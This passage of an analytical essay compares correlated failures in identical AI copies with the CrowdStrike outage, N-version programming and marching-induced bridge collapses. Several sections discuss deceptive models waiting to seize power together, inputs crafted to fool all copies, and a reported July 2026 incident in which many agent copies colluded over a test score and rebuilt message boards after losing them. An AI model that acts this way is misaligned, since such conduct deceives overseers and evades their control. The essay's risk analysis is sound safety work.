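A company can also change its copies a few at a time, which gives it time to notice a fault before the change reaches them all. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to customers' computers running its Falcon software, crashing more than 8 million Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew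 it at 05:27. Withdrawing it protected machines that had not yet received it, but it was 29 July before the company could report about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors online again.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a template in the software expected 21 pieces of information, but the surrounding code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every test and every earlier file accepted any value in the twenty-first place. The July file was the first to require a particular value there, so the software tried to read an item that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

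CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, starting with its own staff and some early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent the smaller files, which describe new kinds of attack, to everyone at once. If it had sent the July file to one machine in a hundred first, about 80,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8 million. The company now releases these files in stages too, and each group runs a new file for a while before the next group gets it.

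Staged release did not catch the other part of the fault, the mismatch between 20 and 21. The mismatch had gone out in February with the program code, and nobody noticed because nothing had yet used the missing item. A gradual release finds only faults that appear during the release, so it would not find the kind of system Christiano worried about, which behaves well until conditions change.

It also takes a lot of checking to find a fault that is less obvious than a crash. Suppose the old model fails on a proportion p of its answers and the new one on p + δ. For the increase to stand out from chance by three standard deviations, someone has to check about

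9p(1 − p)/δ²

answers. If the failure rate rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent, that is about 3,600 answers. If it rises only to 1.1 per cent, it is about 90,000.

The main drawback of staggering updates is delay. CrowdStrike sent these files out fast because they were meant to catch new attacks, and customers who receive them last stay exposed for longer. An AI company repairing a dangerous flaw in its model would face the same problem.

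### Different models side by side

Companies could also run several different models, in the hope that they won't all fail at once. A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson gives some idea of how much protection this offers. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They ran every version on the same million tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million. Programs written separately sometimes failed on the same tests.

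Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed together. Some of the mistakes were subtle, yet several people made them separately. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Programmers at different universities also made the same mistakes, so the shared faults can't have come from one teacher.

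Diversity still helped a great deal. The published counts are enough to calculate how well three versions would have done by majority vote, averaged over every possible trio.

| | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One version | 702 |
| Three versions voting, if failures had been independent | 1 |
| Three versions voting, as they really failed | 37 |

Voting therefore made failures about 19 times rarer, but the theory had predicted they would be more than 600 times rarer. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and did not mean that the method never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done.

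Combining different language models helps less than this, because most of them learn from much the same text. Chen proves that a system that chooses among several models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong. On Chen's mathematics problems, even a perfect chooser could not have scored above 94.8 per cent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that agents from different suppliers may be "the same agent wearing different labels", so one agent's confirmation of another's work is weak evidence that the work is correct.

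Cost used to be the main objection to writing several independent versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that N versions cost about N times as much as one, but notes that language models have made writing programs much cheaper. Running several models still has drawbacks, and TeckNexus lists slower answers, extra administration and the work of keeping up with each supplier's updates.

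Splitting customers evenly between two companies' models, without any voting, means a bad update to one model reaches only half of the customers, unless both companies make the same mistake at the same time.

### Fewer copies at once, and less contact

At Angers the toll-keeper advised Simonet to keep his sections apart. The same advice applied to AI copies would limit how many act at once. If 10,000 copies each have a payment to make, and an operator lets 200 go ahead at a time and checks for five minutes between batches, a shared mistake affects at most 200 payments before someone can stop it. The whole job takes about four hours.

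The safe size of a group depends on whether the copies influence each other. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, reported in August 2026 that small groups of AI agents behaved randomly, but that above a critical size the outcome was nearly certain. They warned that tests on one or a few agents can miss this entirely.

A team led by Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz studied how groups of AI agents come to agree. De Marzo told PsyPost, in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that agents choosing between two equally good options settle on one without being told to agree, because each follows the majority it sees. The team described this with a model physicists use for magnets, in which a number β, the majority force, measures how strongly each agent follows the others. In the simplest version, a lead of m for one option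 becomes tanh(βm) in the next round. When β is 1.5, a lead of 10 percentage points grows to 15 and then 22. When β is 0.8, the same lead shrinks to 8, then 6, and eventually disappears.

Larger groups did not always move towards agreement. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, large groups may split into smaller ones that can each agree, while more capable models can stay coordinated in groups of 1,000 or more. An operator therefore can't use a small trial to choose a safe number of copies, and a number that is safe for today's model may not be safe for a more capable one.

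Agents that can't see each other's choices can't follow a majority, so cutting off contact should remove this effect, though the copies would still share the same weights. It would also stop copies from correcting each other's mistakes and from dividing up the work, which is what makes a group worth running. It can be hard to enforce, since OpenAI's agents set up new message boards within two days of losing the old one.

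### Where the comparison fails

A drum sets the same pace for every soldier, whatever he is thinking about, while copies of a model respond to the content they receive. A 2025 Gradient Institute report on groups of AI agents describes a danger it calls monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The agents don't have to receive those inputs at the same time. A misleading document can fool one copy on Monday and another on Thursday, and the harm may be just as great as if both had been fooled at once.

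An attacker can also choose the input that AI copies receive. Someone who finds wording that fools one copy can expect it to fool most of the others, and can test it beforehand on a copy of their own. Rules about soldiers marching over bridges didn't have to account for deliberate attacks, because nobody wanted either bridge to fall. The riflemen at Broughton were only whistling for fun.

Resonance needs something that stores each push and returns it after a fixed time, as a bridge deck does. Ten thousand customers who each get one wrong answer are harmed separately, so the total harm doesn't depend on the timing of the answers. Some things that copies act on, such as prices and queues, do feed back, but they rarely have a natural frequency. World Commerce Review's *AI and stability* describes AI systems across the financial industry quickly reaching the same decision. After a small shock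 they all keep their investments, which steadies the market, but after a severe one they may all sell, so the effect depends on the size of the shock. Engineers can estimate a bridge's natural frequencies from the sag of its chains, but an AI operator has no equivalent frequency to calculate and avoid.

Copies can also reason about one another. A soldier at the front of the column couldn't work out where a man forty rows behind would step, but a copy can guess what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. Suppose 1,000 copies that can't communicate must each choose one of ten meeting places, and the model gives one place a probability of 70 per cent and splits the rest equally among the other nine. Two copies that sample an answer will agree half the time, compared with a tenth of the time for two people choosing at random. If each copy also reasons that the others will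 probably choose the favourite, nearly all of them will go there. Anwar and colleagues, quoted in PromptRiskDB's *Foundationality May Cause Correlated Failures*, call the shared design of language models both a blessing and a curse, partly because it may help agents cooperate. How reliably today's models can coordinate in this way is uncertain, and the July 2026 agents are poor evidence because they had a message board.

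Operators can use the same ability to balance load. If each copy knows its own number, odd-numbered copies can take one server and even-numbered copies the other. The queues then differ by at most one, a more even split than random choice usually gives.

Finally, many similar actions cause a collapse only if their loads fall on the same weak point. At both bridges, this point was near the buried end of a chain or cable. In CrowdStrike's case, it was the kernel, the core of Windows, where part of the security software runs and an error can stop the whole machine. For copies of a model, it might be a password service, a supplier or a small team that checks the output. If the copies' loads never meet, their similar actions cause many small harms but no collapse.

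Engineers can also repair a weak point without changing anyone's behaviour. Arup added nearly 40 dampers to the Millennium Bridge, at a cost of several million dollars according to ENR's *New Explanation Given for London's Wobbling Millennium Bridge After Two Decades*. About 2,000 people then walked across to test it. In the balance theory's formula, dampers raise c₀, so a larger crowd can cross before the swaying starts to grow by itself.

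### The case for sameness

Using many copies of one model also makes a system easier to check. If a tester runs n tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate is very probably below 3/n. If one model passes 300,000 tests, its failure rate is therefore very probably below one in 100,000. Splitting the same tests among five models, again with no failures, would show only that each model's rate is very probably below one in 20,000. An audit or repair of one model covers every copy. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o from everyone at once.

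United Nations University's *Invisible Handshake* makes the usual comparison with farming, where a single crop is efficient and productive, but only up to a point. Where that point lies depends on what it takes to cause harm. Suppose each model has a one in ten chance of having a hidden serious flaw, independently of the others.

| | One model everywhere | Five different models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model in use is flawed | 10% | 41% |
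| Every model in use is flawed | 10% | 0.001% |

Suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw, independent of the others. If a single flawed copy can do the damage, for example by leaking a secret that all the copies hold, using five models instead of one raises the risk to about 41 per cent. If the damage requires every copy to fail, five models lower the risk to 0.001 per cent, although the real figure would be higher because real models share flaws. A hospital that needs at least one working model therefore has reason to keep a second as a backup, while a company worried about break-ins has more reason to run one model and test it thoroughly.

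### Hubinger's argument and the replies

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger asked what sameness would mean for much more powerful systems. Hubinger expected most AI systems to be alike during a takeoff, a period in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable. Training an advanced model would cost vastly more than running it, so most organisations would buy or license an existing one. Rivals would imitate a method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. The first advanced model would also help build its successors, which would probably resemble it.

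If so, Hubinger argued, the systems would all be about equally aligned with people's intentions, or all misaligned. They could cooperate easily, which would make wars between them less likely. But if a deceptive model got through training, its copies would be running everywhere and could wait to act together until they were able to succeed. People would get no warning from a smaller failure, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the first model was aligned.

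One reader replied that systems can share a training method and still differ in the data that companies use to adapt them, and that alignment probably depends heavily on this adaptation. Hubinger answered that adapting a sufficiently general model only points it at a task and doesn't change what it is trying to achieve. OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the July 2026 incident give the reader's view some support, because a different system prompt and software could make the same weights behave much better. But a prompt may hide the tendency that concerned Hubinger without removing it.

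The reader also pointed out that people are built much alike and still fail to cooperate. Even identical systems can conflict if each wants the best for its own user. Hubinger agreed that this could happen, but he expected the most dangerous bargaining to be between aligned and misaligned systems. He thought those two kinds of system would never exist at the same time.

They disagreed most about warnings. The reader said a system might be too incompetent to hide what it was doing, get caught in a deception, or gamble because it was about to be replaced. A researcher might also demonstrate the problem. Any of these could happen even if all the systems were alike. Hubinger thought that a coordinated group would be harder to catch, and that a system would have less reason to gamble if its replacement had similar goals. A third participant added that AI systems might learn to deceive, and to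 judge their own chances, before they were able to seize power, in which case their first attempt would succeed. The reader asked why such systems wouldn't deceive people over smaller things first, for example by talking a chief executive out of a company's money.

In the July attack, hundreds of copies cooperated readily, as Hubinger expected. But the reader was also right that they would do it clumsily, over a test score, and that people would find out. METR found no long-term plan behind the attack, so it is weak evidence about a system that would wait.

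### Two readings of the precedent

The hopeful reading of the bridge collapses is that people learned from a small accident. Twenty men were hurt at Broughton and nobody died. Newspapers spread the warning within days, and the precaution was free and easy to understand. By 1850 a toll-keeper in another country was giving it as routine advice. Small accidents are likely to come first because there are more small bridges than large ones. AI has had small accidents too. Nobody died in the July attack, and outside researchers published a detailed account of it within weeks.

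On the worried reading, the men who fell at Broughton were mostly lucky, because they landed in two feet of water. Nineteen years later, at Angers, an officer probably gave the recommended order to break step, and 226 people died. The rule covered marching, the part of the first accident that everyone could see and remember, but not the buried ends of the chains, which Drewry had warned about in print three years before work on the Angers bridge began. At Angers there was also a gale, and eight times as many men were on the deck. Similarly, a ban on message boards or a better system prompt might prevent a repeat of July 2026 but do nothing about a failure that doesn't depend on message boards or the system prompt.

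The two readings match on what happened but differ on what people usually learn from it. At Broughton the repairers dealt with the bad joints, but the lesson that spread was about marching. CrowdStrike drew both kinds of lesson in 2024. It began releasing its files in stages and changed the software so that a missing twenty-first item would no longer crash the computer.
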